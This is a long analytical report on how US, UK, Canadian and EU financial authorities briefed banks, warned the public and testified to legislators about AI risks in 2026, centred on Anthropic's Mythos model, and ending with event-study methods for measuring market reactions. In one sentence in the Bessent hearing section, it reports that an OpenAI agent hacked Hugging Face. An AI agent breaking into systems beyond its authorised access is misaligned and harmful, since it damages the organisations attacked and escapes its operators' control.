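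Shah adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, might call the bank's security unreasonable. That argument is weaker because the law largely exempts banks from FTC enforcement, though bank regulators can apply the same standard.

Shah proposes that agencies write a confidential summary after each private briefing and that each bank pass it to its board's risk committee. Officials may dislike this because lawyers can demand documents in court and because a written text limits what supervisors can say later. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions, which the agencies cannot correct. His proposal would also have helped the banks that were not invited, since the Treasury could have removed the sensitive parts of the summary and sent those banks the rest.

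The leak then turned the meeting into a public warning, and people learned that officials were alarmed before they learned much about why. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about systemic risk and unrelated to the Trump administration's legal battle with Anthropic. A later Bloomberg article reported that officials had raised no specific threat, which was the detail most likely to calm people.

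The meeting also prompted advice to companies outside finance. On 15 April, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told clients in all industries to review their patching, suppliers, access controls and threat detection. It acknowledged that none of these measures was new, but said the urgency of the meeting was a reason to give them more attention.

Some companies patched their software because of the leak, which made everyone a little safer. But they were responding to the briefing's guest list and short notice, because officials had published nothing else.

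When Bessent spoke publicly, he gave people less they could act on than he had given the bankers. PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* reports that when Fox News asked him on 3 May whether Americans needed to worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, he replied, "You should." He said that banks were working on their defences but mentioned no specific measures. The bankers could run a model and fix what it found, but he did not tell depositors whether changing their passwords or moving their money would help.

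### Warning about a model the Fed did not have

The Fed had urged banks to use Mythos but lacked access to it for at least three months, according to a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Anthropic added more than 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, but on 15 July Kevin Warsh, who had by then succeeded Powell, told the Senate that he was still asking for access, for the Fed and for other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. A week later, CNBC could not establish whether the Fed had since gained access. The Treasury had also still been seeking access in April, a week after the meeting, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*.

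The officials therefore probably knew only second-hand what the model could do. Anthropic had briefed them, and it had also been talking to two government bodies that deal with cybersecurity and AI testing, but the Fed could not try the model on its own systems. Listeners may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a banker thinks there is a 50% chance that Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic says, and that any source is right 80% of the time. One confirmation raises her estimate to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If the Fed is only repeating what Anthropic told it, she should stay at 80%.

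Anthropic also had an interest in the message, since officials were encouraging large banks to use its product. That is a reason for a regulator to check the company's claims, though it does not make them false.

The Fed could draw on its own knowledge to judge the other half of the warning. It examines banks and runs payment systems, so it knows far better than an AI company what would happen if several large banks lost their records in the same week. The banks that were getting Anthropic's model could soon check the company's claims themselves. Small banks and the public could not, so they had to rely on the officials' judgement.

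The Fed's own payment systems were a more practical concern. Mueller describes fears of outages in these systems, and without Mythos the Fed could not run the check it wanted banks to run. CNBC slightly overstated the problem when it wrote that this left the Fed vulnerable, because the Fed has other ways to test its software and CNBC itself said it was unclear whether the repairs had to wait for Mythos.

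Bowman handled the uncertainty well. She described in general terms how the model could help defenders and attackers, and said the Fed would consider its approach "as we learn more about this tool". An authority can give a useful second-hand warning as long as it says where the information came from.

### How other authorities handled the same news

| Where | In private | In public |
| --- | --- | --- |
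| United States | Bank chiefs meet Bessent and Powell on 7 April | Hassett confirms the meeting on 10 April; the Fed publishes Bowman's remarks on 1 May |
| Canada | The finance ministry, the Bank of Canada and bank executives meet on 10 April | The ministry confirms the meeting and its subject |
| United Kingdom | Authorities contact the largest banks and the National Cyber Security Centre; an industry group meets on 22 April | Andrew Bailey speaks on 14 April; the industry group issues a statement on 22 April; three authorities issue a joint statement on 15 May |
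| FSB members | Anthropic agrees to brief them on weaknesses that Mythos found | Bailey calls the model "a very serious challenge" |

Canada's approach differed slightly from the American one, but the difference mattered. A finance ministry spokesperson told Reuters that officials and bankers had met to discuss cybersecurity and that Anthropic's model had come up. A ministry can make such a statement in two sentences. Here it kept the discussion private without hiding the meeting, so a reporter who learned of the meeting had much less of a story.

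British authorities were in urgent contact with the National Cyber Security Centre and planned to warn major banks, insurers and exchanges within a fortnight, according to Retail Banker International, citing the Financial Times. That list was broader than the American one from the start. Bailey spoke publicly before those briefings, saying at Columbia University on 14 April that Anthropic might have found a way "to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). The remark contained no instruction, but he was calling on regulators to understand the model quickly, which they were in a position to do.

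Bailey was speaking in the week of the IMF and World Bank spring meetings in Washington. Mythos dominated discussions there, though most policymakers had expected them to be about the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bailey also asked Anthropic to brief FSB members on the weaknesses it had found in the financial system's defences, and CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that the company agreed. This is probably the best use of a private channel in the episode, because publishing the details would have helped attackers, and FSB members could pass them to the firms that needed them.

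The British authorities also tried reassurance. Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that on 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England declared the industry "prepared" for frontier AI. The group includes major financial firms, so they were partly judging themselves. They also had little time to test their defences, since Anthropic had said only on 16 April that it would bring Mythos to UK financial institutions in the coming week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

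The message sounded different by the next day, when *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the Bank and UK Finance had warned banks and insurers to use AI to strengthen their defences. A firm can be prepared and still have work to do, but a reader who saw both reports would have had trouble deciding how worried to be.

Unlike the American meeting, the joint statement of 15 May gave every firm the same text at the same time. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) lists the abilities firms needed, which were to prevent, detect, contain and respond to attacks. By then, the largest American banks had had a head start of more than a month. In the euro area, the ECB published its letter with deadlines for large banks in July, more than seven weeks after the joint statement. The strongest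 combination would have been the American meeting in the first week and the British text in the second.

### Northern Rock and IndyMac

The April 2026 leak concerned a threat to everybody's software and a group of large banks, so depositors had no reason to run from any one bank. Disclosure can be much more dangerous when it concerns a single weak bank, as two cases from the last financial crisis show.

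Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that raised most of its money in financial markets. By the summer of 2007, retail deposits made up only 23% of its liabilities. The markets seized up in August, and in September the Bank of England agreed to lend to it. The authorities planned to announce the loan on Monday 17 September, but as rumours spread they brought the date forward to Friday the 14th. The BBC broke the news on Thursday evening, and on Friday depositors queued outside the branches.

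The authorities hoped that central bank support would reassure people, but many depositors took it as proof that the bank was in trouble. They had good reason to queue, because deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. A saver with £35,000 stood to lose £3,300 if the bank failed. The queues disappeared after the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, promised on 17 September that the government would guarantee the bank's deposits.

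Mervyn King, then Governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that he would have preferred to lend to Northern Rock in secret but that European rules on market-sensitive information prevented it. The European Commission disputed his reading. The economist Hyun Song Shin argued in *Reflections on Northern Rock* (2009) that the worst damage came before depositors queued to withdraw their money, when professional lenders stopped renewing their loans. The House of Commons Treasury Committee held Northern Rock's directors mainly responsible for its difficulties. If Shin and the committee are right, the leak determined when depositors ran, but a secret loan would not have fixed the bank's business.

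On 26 June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer wrote to the regulators of IndyMac, a large Californian mortgage lender, that he was worried about its survival, and he made the letter public. Depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, roughly 7% of the bank's deposits, and regulators closed it on 11 July.

IndyMac's main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, blamed the bank's failure on the run that followed Schumer's letter. Schumer replied that the regulator had tolerated years of reckless lending. The timing cannot settle the argument, because IndyMac announced on 7 July that it was ending most of its mortgage lending and cutting more than half of its staff, and some depositors were surely reacting to that news.

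The Treasury's inspector general later concluded that unsafe lending had caused IndyMac's failure, though the run had affected its timing. The regulator's discretion had protected the bank from scrutiny as well as from panic. The inspector general found that one of the regulator's officials had let IndyMac backdate $18 million of new capital, which made the bank look healthier than it was.

Although neither case proves that silence would have saved the bank, both show that a disclosure can determine when a bank fails, and that it does the most harm when depositors learn of the weakness before anyone has promised to protect them. If a cyberattack damaged one bank's records, news of a private meeting between its managers and the central bank could have the same effect.

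### Choosing a channel

Officials should first determine who can act on the information. If only one bank can fix the problem, they should brief that bank privately. If thousands of banks and their suppliers can act, a private briefing is at most the first step, and officials should decide before holding it when they will advise everyone else.

A central bank that thinks AI share prices are too high, however, should warn everyone at once, because anyone warned privately could sell before the rest of the market knows. Reassurance should also be public. The hedge fund investors who heard Bessent dismiss systemic risk in October learned his opinion before everyone else and could trade on it.

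Next, officials should ask whether the information would help an attacker. Unrepaired flaws and security test results should stay private. Bailey followed this principle in July when he responded to a newspaper article criticising the Bank of England's cyber defences. His *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026) defended them but said, "For obvious security reasons we do not discuss our defences in detail," so readers could not check their quality for themselves. General advice to patch faster rarely needs to be given privately.

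Officials should also assume that a meeting with important people will leak. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others. With 12 people, the chance that nobody talks is 54%. With 30, once assistants and security teams know, it falls to 21%. The April meeting stayed secret for two days. If a supplier needs ten days to repair a flaw, officials should not describe that flaw to a group of chief executives.

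The last step is to write the public statement before sending the invitations, and to choose who will read it out. On 7 April, the Treasury and the Fed could have issued a very short statement saying that they had met the largest banks to discuss AI tools that find software flaws, that they knew of no attack under way (if that was true), and that all banks would receive the same general advice by the end of the week. Hassett would then have had a text to read, and small banks would have known that help was coming.

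If the meeting concerns a single fragile bank, the statement must also tell depositors what protects their money. Darling's guarantee calmed Northern Rock's depositors on the Monday, but they had needed it the previous Thursday evening, when the BBC broke the news.

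## Answering legislators: testimony on AI risk

At a hearing, legislators choose the questions, and the official has to answer at once while traders listen. Officials have more control over private briefings, where they decide who attends, and public warnings, where they decide what to include.

### How testimony works

A witness normally submits a written statement, which colleagues have checked in advance, reads out some or all of it, and then answers questions without a script. In the US House of Representatives, each member usually gets five minutes for both questions and answers, but a hearing can last hours because there are many members. C-SPAN's *The Hearing Room Treasury Secy. Bessent Testifies on U.S. Economy* (2026), a broadcast of Scott Bessent's testimony on FSOC's annual report, filled a slot of nearly three and a half hours.

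US law lets the Fed send its testimony to Congress without White House approval. The Treasury Secretary has no such protection, so the Secretary's prepared statement reflects the administration's policy as well as the Treasury's analysis.

Anyone who knowingly lies to a congressional committee may commit a crime, with or without an oath. British committees rarely ask witnesses to swear one, but the House of Commons can treat a deliberately misleading answer as contempt. Because these rules punish false answers but not vague ones, a nervous witness has good reason to be vague. American officials were recently reminded of the danger when the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into Jerome Powell's 2025 testimony as Fed chair, on a matter unrelated to AI. A federal judge found that the investigation was an improper attempt to make him cut interest rates or resign, and it is now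 suspended, according to Traders Union's *Federal Reserve to deliver monetary policy testimony to Congress in July* (2026).

Markets are often open during a hearing. Kevin Warsh's first hearing as Fed chair was due to start at 10am on 14 July 2026, half an hour after the New York stock market opens. Inflation was at a three-year high, and investingLive's *Warsh's first Humphrey-Hawkins testimony will test his inflation resolve with lawmakers* (2026) predicted that anything he said about prices would move markets quickly. A careless remark about AI shares could also have moved them quickly.

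### Which appearances the law requires

A 1978 law requires the Fed chair to appear before a House and a Senate committee every February and July. Warsh said in his statement that some Fed communications are discretionary, "but not this one". But a committee still has to schedule the hearing, and Traders Union reports that French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, did not schedule one for Powell in February 2026.

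The Treasury Secretary must testify on FSOC's annual report and, separately, on the state of the international financial system. The second was the formal subject of Bessent's hearing on 15 September, according to Legis1. Neither requirement mentions AI, so AI comes up only if the witness or a legislator raises it.

The chair of the Senate Banking Committee decides whether it holds a hearing about AI itself. In June, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior minority member, urged its Republican chair, Tim Scott, to call Bessent to one. Her letter, on the committee's website, accused the administration of failing to oversee the AI industry.

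Committees can also question less senior officials. In March 2026, the House committee heard from senior supervisors at four federal agencies about how regulators keep up with technology, according to Nimitz Tech's *No Cop on the Beat?* (2026). The hearing took place 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Supervisors at this level often know more than their bosses about what examiners find inside banks, but they have less authority to make commitments.

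In the UK, regulators' regular appearances before Parliament depend mostly on convention. The House of Commons Treasury Committee questions the Governor of the Bank of England and his colleagues several times a year and can call other witnesses when it wants.

In the EU, the ECB's president must present an annual report to the European Parliament, whose committees can also ask her to appear. She appears about four times a year. The chairs of the ECB's Supervisory Board and the ESRB have similar duties. EU law also provides for both chairs to hold confidential discussions with the parliamentary committee's leaders, so they can raise a concern with a few legislators without making it known to traders.

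In September 2017, members of the European Parliament's economic committee asked whether the ECB would regulate bitcoin. Mario Draghi, then its president, replied that the bank did not have the power to ban or regulate it. This short answer was useful because legislators who wanted rules then knew they would have to seek them elsewhere. An ECB witness would have to give much the same answer about the release of a frontier AI model.

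### Warsh before the House and Senate, 14 and 15 July 2026

Warsh (2026) submitted the same written statement, *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress*, to both committees. He called business investment the most striking feature of the economy and attributed much of it to data centres and their equipment. High-tech spending had grown by nearly 25% in a year. He wrote that the Fed did not know how much the economy would benefit and was monitoring what AI meant for inflation and the labour market. He did not mention AI share prices, the industry's debts or AI-assisted cyberattacks.

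House members also asked mostly about work. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, raised AI's effect on jobs. Warsh replied that AI "hasn't displaced workers at this point" and seemed to have made them a bit more productive, but he could not tell whether this would last. He said the Fed was thinking about what the economy would look like in 12 to 18 months. Emanuel Cleaver, another Democrat, asked about the arts and professions that AI might make obsolete, and Warsh referred him to a new Fed task force on productivity and jobs.

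Warsh was more optimistic elsewhere. He told Stephen Lynch, also a Democrat, that the United States was "likely to be a big winner" from AI, though he added that he did not want to sound complacent. He told the Republican Bryan Steil that there would be more work and higher wages if AI followed the pattern of earlier technologies. He then said that this shock was probably larger than those, which weakens the prediction considerably. FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI ‘hasn’t displaced workers’ so far, has boosted productivity* (2026) has only the encouraging part in its headline.

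The hearing format left little time to discuss AI in depth. *Gottheimer Questions New Federal Reserve Chair Warsh On AI* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, lists mortgages, youth gambling and deposit insurance among the subjects he raised alongside AI. If he had the usual five minutes, AI took up one or two of them.

Senate Democrats questioned who was advising the Fed. The task force's three members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. Tina Smith asked whether any of them had experience in the labour market, and suggested that workers might not trust people likely to get richer from AI. Warsh called it "a fair question" and pointed to Jones's research on how new technology affects workers. He did not offer to add a member, and said the task force might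 have "a credibility deficit" in her view but did not in his.

He did make two promises. He expected the task force to hear from workers and employers affected by AI, and he gave Lisa Blunt Rochester his "commitment" to keep the Fed's attention on ordinary households and businesses, according to FedScoop's *Fed won’t outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026). Anyone can check the first promise by looking at whom the task force meets, but the second is too general for anyone to show that he broke it.

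Warsh also gave investors little of the guidance they wanted on interest rates, although he gave his most detailed account yet of the changes he was making at the Fed, according to Mena's *Takeaways from Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh’s first congressional testimony*. Axios' *Fed's Warsh stays mum on rate plans, pledges price stability* (2026) explains that he wants to end the Fed's habit of signalling its future policy. One of his task forces is studying the risks of how the Fed communicates. Given these views, he will probably say little about future dangers from AI either, however worried he is.

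Williams (2026), in *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*, reports that Warsh criticised past bailouts without ruling out future ones. He had good reason not to commit, because lenders might have lent more against AI shares if he had promised to rescue them, and might be quicker to withdraw their money in a crisis if he had ruled it out.

Warsh's calm about AI and finance stood out that month. The ESRB and the ECB had warned about AI-assisted hacking a week earlier, and the Bank of England's July report covered both hacking and share prices. Half of the market contacts in the Fed's own spring survey had named AI as a risk. FSOC, which includes Warsh, discussed AI's financial impact on 15 July, the same day he testified to the Senate. His most useful answer about financial stability that day was probably that he was still asking for access to Mythos.

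By November, Warsh's scenarios for AI included a slump and a rise in unemployment. It would be unfair to conclude that he had hidden these possibilities in July, because the law makes monetary policy the subject of the July hearings and the legislators asked mainly about jobs. His caution about the labour market was also consistent with what he had said as a nominee, when he told senators that the Fed needed better data before basing policy on AI, according to New Kerala's *Fed Nominee Warsh*. But his July testimony contained very little about AI as a threat to banks or markets.

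### Bessent before the House, 15 September 2026

Bessent testified three days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the leading AI companies to slow down together. President Trump had rejected the idea. Williams reports that members of both parties expressed anxiety about AI at the hearing. *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026), the fullest account, names three questioners, all Democrats.

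Juan Vargas asked what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent said the Treasury had been "working on safety nonstop since the release of Mythos" and that the government should not exempt AI companies from liability. When Vargas asked him to say more, he said the companies were offering to slow down together but wanted "a waiver on liability" in return.

Treasury Secretary Bessent's answer to lawmakers combined two separate requests. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss safety without being accused of collusion. A company with such a waiver could still be fully liable if its model hurt someone. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for disasters, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*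 (Wright, 2026) describes both requests and reports that Bessent saw even the antitrust waiver as a step towards letting the companies write their own rules. That worry is reasonable, but a legislator who heard only his answer could have thought that Amodei wanted immunity from lawsuits.

Bessent gave Ritchie Torres a more reassuring answer. He said that the administration had met AI companies and financial firms since an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July, and that the "largest banks" had "very good cybersecurity resilience". This may well be true, but small banks had spent much of the year asking for access to the same tools. His answer also did not cover the Fed's payment systems, although Mueller had reported in June that threats to them were part of the reason Bessent became interested in AI.

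The most concrete information was about Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury runs with the government's cybersecurity agency. It coordinates efforts to find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches. Bessent told Gottheimer that "our mandate is with the financial sector" and that the Treasury was using Gold Eagle to share what it had learned with other industries. Legislators can follow up by asking, for example, how many small banks take part.

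Bessent also wanted American companies to release more open-source AI models to compete with China. He told the committee that Chinese firms train their models on the output of closed American ones, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). Open models also pose a risk to banks, because criminals can download them and remove their safeguards.

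Bessent said a good deal about AI in other settings. In February he had presented FSOC's annual report, with AI among four priorities (Bessent, *Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*). FedScoop (2026) covered that month's two hearings. A week after the September hearing, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported that he was still arguing against shielding the companies from liability, and *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) covered an interview he gave to Axios.

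| 2026 | Setting | Bessent's message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | House and Senate hearings on FSOC's report | There is "a great amount of learning to do"; banks should adopt AI gradually |
| May | Fox News | Americans should worry about AI hacking into bank accounts |
| 15 September | House hearing | AI companies must be liable for harm; the largest banks are resilient |
| Early October | Interview with Axios | AI companies must own their risks; the US will propose an incident warning system with China |
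| 21 October | Private investor conference | "I don't see a systemic problem" |

The October remark concerned the AI investment boom, while most of the others concerned safety or cyberattacks, so it does not contradict them. But the setting made it much harder to challenge. Bessent was interviewed for 30 minutes by the head of a hedge fund in front of hundreds of financiers, according to Hedgeweek. Tickets cost at least $7,500 and journalists could not attend. He argued that today's AI companies, unlike those of the dotcom bubble, are profitable and that their founders have large personal stakes in them. A legislator could have replied that founders' stakes do not protect people who lend to data centres.

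Bessent spoke during a global sell-off in technology shares, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026), so the investors in the room had a financial stake in his opinion. The Treasury answered that the event had raised more than $1 million for charity and that he had said the same things in public before. If so, he would have lost nothing by letting reporters in. Janet Yellen, a former Treasury Secretary, said that she had always made sure journalists could attend her talks.

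### The attorneys general write to Congress

On 24 September, nine days after Bessent's hearing, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported on a letter from state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, most of whom are elected. Federal banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance all year, but the attorneys general wanted Congress to address AI agents.

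They know less than federal officials about the health of large banks, because they do not supervise those banks or see their confidential data. But they receive complaints from consumers and sue companies under state law, so they may notice fraud or unfair treatment by an AI agent before a bank examiner does. Their letter is therefore better evidence about harm to customers and gaps in the law than about whether a major bank might fail.

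The attorneys general also have different incentives. They can speak sooner because the Treasury and the Fed would have to deal with any run that a warning caused. They also have an interest in strict rules that leave room for state enforcement, while Bessent had an interest in showing that the administration was already managing the problem.

Bessent and the attorneys general disagreed less about the danger than about how to address it. Bessent had told Americans in May that they should worry, and in September he said liability would keep AI companies careful. The attorneys general wanted rules in addition to liability. Liability works only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it. That is difficult to prove when several banks' AI agents sell the same asset in the same minute, so the attorneys general had the better argument, at least for dangers to the whole financial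 system.

### The UK Treasury Committee's inquiry

British legislators took longer over their questions and got more of the answers in writing. The Treasury Committee opened its inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee published the letters on 9 October, six days before it questioned the regulators, so members could compare the regulators' testimony with the letters.

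The hearing on 15 October 2025 came a week after the FPC warned about AI companies' share prices. The official transcript, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025), records 76 questions to four witnesses. Jessica Rusu and David Geale represented the FCA, Tom Mutton was on the Bank of England's staff, and Jonathan Hall was an external member of the FPC. Hall had more freedom than the others because external members are there to give their own judgement and do not manage the Bank's supervisors.

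The FCA held that its existing rules were flexible enough to cover AI. Its Consumer Duty, for example, already requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, as Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains. A firm cannot escape a general duty like this by changing its technology, but a bank may not know how the duty applies to an AI agent until the FCA punishes someone.

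The House of Commons Treasury Committee kept asking questions after the hearing. On 20 October, the day an outage at Amazon's cloud business disrupted several British banks, its chair, Meg Hillier, wrote to the Treasury minister responsible for financial services. She received a reply, wrote again on 4 November and received a second reply, according to the committee's dated list of letters. In Washington, members question witnesses in five-minute slots and rarely have time to ask a question again.

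The House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026, when more than three-quarters of UK financial firms were using AI. The committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Hillier told Reuters she was not confident that the system was ready for a major AI incident, according to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*.

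BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that the committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests in which automated systems cause a market shock. It also gave the FCA until the end of 2026 to explain in detail how its consumer protection rules cover AI and how well senior managers need to understand the technology. Hillier, in *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*, complained that the government had held the power for a year to bring critical technology suppliers under the regulators' oversight but had not named a single company.

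Sarah Breeden replied for the Bank of England on 1 April. She agreed that AI had broad and complex implications for finance, but rejected the phrase "wait and see" and described the Bank's work as proactive. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury acknowledged both the opportunities and the risks in its reply.

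Breeden and the committee could both have been right, because a regulator can survey firms, hold meetings and study AI closely without making any new rules. The committee called this waiting because no AI-specific rules had appeared, while the Bank counted its study of AI as action. A commitment with a date would have done more to settle the disagreement than an adjective describing the Bank's approach.

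The replies were out of date by the time they were published. The House of Commons Treasury Committee published them on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden had signed hers six days before Anthropic announced Mythos, and by the time it appeared Andrew Bailey had already warned about the model in New York. Someone who read her reply and his warning that week could have thought that the Bank's two most senior voices on financial stability disagreed, when Breeden had simply written earlier. A short covering note about Mythos would have helped. Written replies are more careful than live answers, but they take longer, and this response was published nearly three months after the committee's report.

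### What pulls a witness away from a plain answer

An official who wants a new power has a reason to emphasise the danger it would address. When Warsh told senators that the Fed still lacked access to Mythos, he was both reporting a fact and making a case for access. This is not necessarily bad, since the official who needs a tool often knows why it is needed. A legislator can ask what the witness would do with the power in the first month.

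Regulators defending their past supervision may instead play down a danger or point to work already in progress, because admitting that the danger is serious means explaining why they did not act sooner. IndyMac's main regulator went further and blamed the bank's failure on a senator's letter. The Bank of England's reply to the "wait and see" charge was much milder, but Breeden was still judging her own institution's record.

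Loyalty to the government affects ministers' testimony more than that of other witnesses. Trump had rejected a slowdown in AI development before Bessent testified, so Bessent could hardly have supported one publicly. His testimony is good evidence of what the administration will do, but weaker evidence of what he or his staff think about the danger. Legislators who want to know that may learn more from career supervisors.

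A witness may also worry about moving prices. If a legislator asks whether AI shares are overpriced, saying yes could start a sell-off, and saying no could encourage people to borrow more. Refusing to answer can also alarm traders if the witness has answered similar questions before. It is usually safest to repeat the wording of the latest financial stability report and say that the assessment has not changed. This sounds evasive, but if the assessment is in fact unchanged, it gives listeners useful information.

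### Telling an informative answer from an evasive one

A witness's answer is informative if the witness would have answered differently had the facts been different. Suppose a legislator is 70% sure that the largest banks have strong cyber defences. If their defences are strong, a Treasury Secretary will praise them 95% of the time. If he would also praise weak defences 80% of the time, to avoid a panic, his praise should raise her confidence only to 73%. If he would praise weak defences just 20% of the time, the same praise should raise it to 92%.

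Reassurance from an official whose job includes keeping people calm is weaker evidence than an admission that embarrasses him. In July, for example, Warsh admitted that the Fed was still asking for access to Mythos. This was embarrassing because the Fed had told banks to use the model, so he had little reason to say it unless it was true.

Bessent evaded a yes-or-no question about AI agents at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in June. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that agents needed "a strong fiduciary regime", meaning a legal duty to act in their customers' interests, and asked whether Bessent agreed. Bessent replied that a White House order on AI "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety" and mentioned his contacts with the AI companies, as FedScoop reports. His answer would have fit almost any question about AI, and it left unclear whether he thought agents should owe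 customers this duty.

A witness can admit ignorance without being evasive by saying what would resolve it. Warsh told Gottheimer what the recent data on jobs showed, what he did not know, and how far ahead the Fed was looking. Gottheimer can ask him the same question in a year and compare the answers. He could not do that if Warsh had said only that the Fed was watching AI "with open eyes", as he told Cleaver.

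Legislators can make evasion harder by asking for a fact that the witness must know. A witness can answer "Are the payment systems safe?" with general reassurance. But if asked "On what date did the Fed first test its own payment systems with Mythos?", the witness must give a date, admit that the Fed hasn't done so, or obviously refuse to answer. A witness who can't answer publicly for security reasons can offer to do so in a closed session.

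## Measuring how markets react to a warning

Share prices change throughout the trading day, so it is hard to tell whether a warning caused the price movement that follows it. Economists usually rely on an event study, which tests whether prices moved unusually around the time the news came out.

### How an event study works

The analyst first works out the earliest time traders could have known about the warning. Bailey sent his August 2026 letter to ministers on a Friday, and the FSB published it the following Monday. Monday is the right date for the study unless a minister leaked the letter before then.

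Next, the analyst predicts how the shares would have performed without the news. Suppose that over the past year a basket of AI shares has typically moved by 1.5% whenever the wider market moved by 1%. If the market fell by 0.8% on the day of the warning, the analyst would predict a 1.2% fall in the basket. The analyst then subtracts the predicted change from the actual change. If the basket fell by 2.5%, its abnormal return, the part of the change that the wider market does not explain, is −1.3%.

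Last, the analyst compares this figure with abnormal returns on ordinary days, when no official has spoken. Those returns are rarely zero, because companies still report results and large investors still trade. If the basket's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5%, it will exceed 1.5% in either direction on about a third of ordinary days. The analyst therefore cannot distinguish an abnormal return of −1.3% from noise.

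The subtraction can understate the effect on AI shares because they make up so much of the market. Suppose they are 40% of the index, and a warning pushes them down by 3% while all other shares do not move. The index falls by 1.2%, so the model predicts a fall of 1.8% for the AI basket and leaves an abnormal return of only −1.2%, less than half of the actual effect. An analyst can avoid this by using an index that leaves out AI companies.

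### How large a reaction must be

By convention, an analyst reports a reaction only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, this gives the following thresholds:

| Test | Smallest move that counts as a reaction |
| --- | --- |
| One warning, one day | 2.9% |
| Average of 16 warnings, one day each | 0.7% |
| One warning, 30 minutes | 0.8% |
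| One warning, 25 trading days | 14.7% |

The first figure is 1.96 times 1.5%. Averaging over 16 warnings divides the noise by four, the square root of 16. A New York trading day has 13 half-hours, so using a 30-minute window instead of a full day divides the noise by about 3.6, the square root of 13. Using a 25-day window multiplies the one-day noise by five.

If the AI basket were worth $10 trillion, a warning could reduce its value by $250 billion in a day without passing the first test. The thresholds also understate how large an effect must be for reliable detection. A warning whose true effect was exactly 2.9% would pass only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured effect as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect would have to be about 4.2%.

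A 30-minute window works only if the analyst knows to the minute when traders got the news and if they reacted at once. It would miss a pension fund that read a financial stability report over the weekend and sold on Tuesday. Prices are also usually more volatile just after the market opens, so the threshold for counting a price move as a reaction should be higher then.

An analyst who runs many tests can also find a reaction where none exists. If a warning has no effect on any of 20 independent baskets of shares, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant reaction at the 5% level. A chart of one share falling after a regulator's speech is weak evidence if readers don't know how many other shares the analyst checked.

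### Reports from 37 central banks

*Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2014) is the largest study of official warnings. It covers more than 1,000 reports and speeches from 37 central banks over 14 years. A 2011 working-paper version breaks the total down into 367 financial stability reports and 768 speeches and interviews by governors. Software scored each text for optimism, and the top third counted as optimistic and the bottom third as pessimistic.

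For each country, Born and colleagues predicted the return on financial companies' shares from global financial shares, the day of the week and recent conditions in the national market. They based the predictions only on days at least 60 trading days from any report or speech. They then checked whether shares rose after an optimistic text and fell after a pessimistic one.

Shares moved in the direction of a report's tone, by 0.27% on the day of the report and by as much as 1.6% after 50 trading days. Nearly all of the lasting effect came from optimistic reports, after which shares did about 2.2% better than predicted over 25 days and 3.1% better over 55. Over the first four days after a pessimistic report, shares did worse than predicted in 61% of cases, by 0.7% on average. That average was not statistically significant, and the effect had disappeared after 20 days.

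This is reassuring for an official who fears starting a crash, but the timing of the warning matters. Before September 2007, when the financial crisis reached Northern Rock, shares were still about 1% below their predicted level 25 days after a pessimistic report. Once the crisis was under way, reports had no systematic effect. A warning during an AI boom is more like the pre-crisis reports, but the average report didn't cause anything close to a crash in either period.

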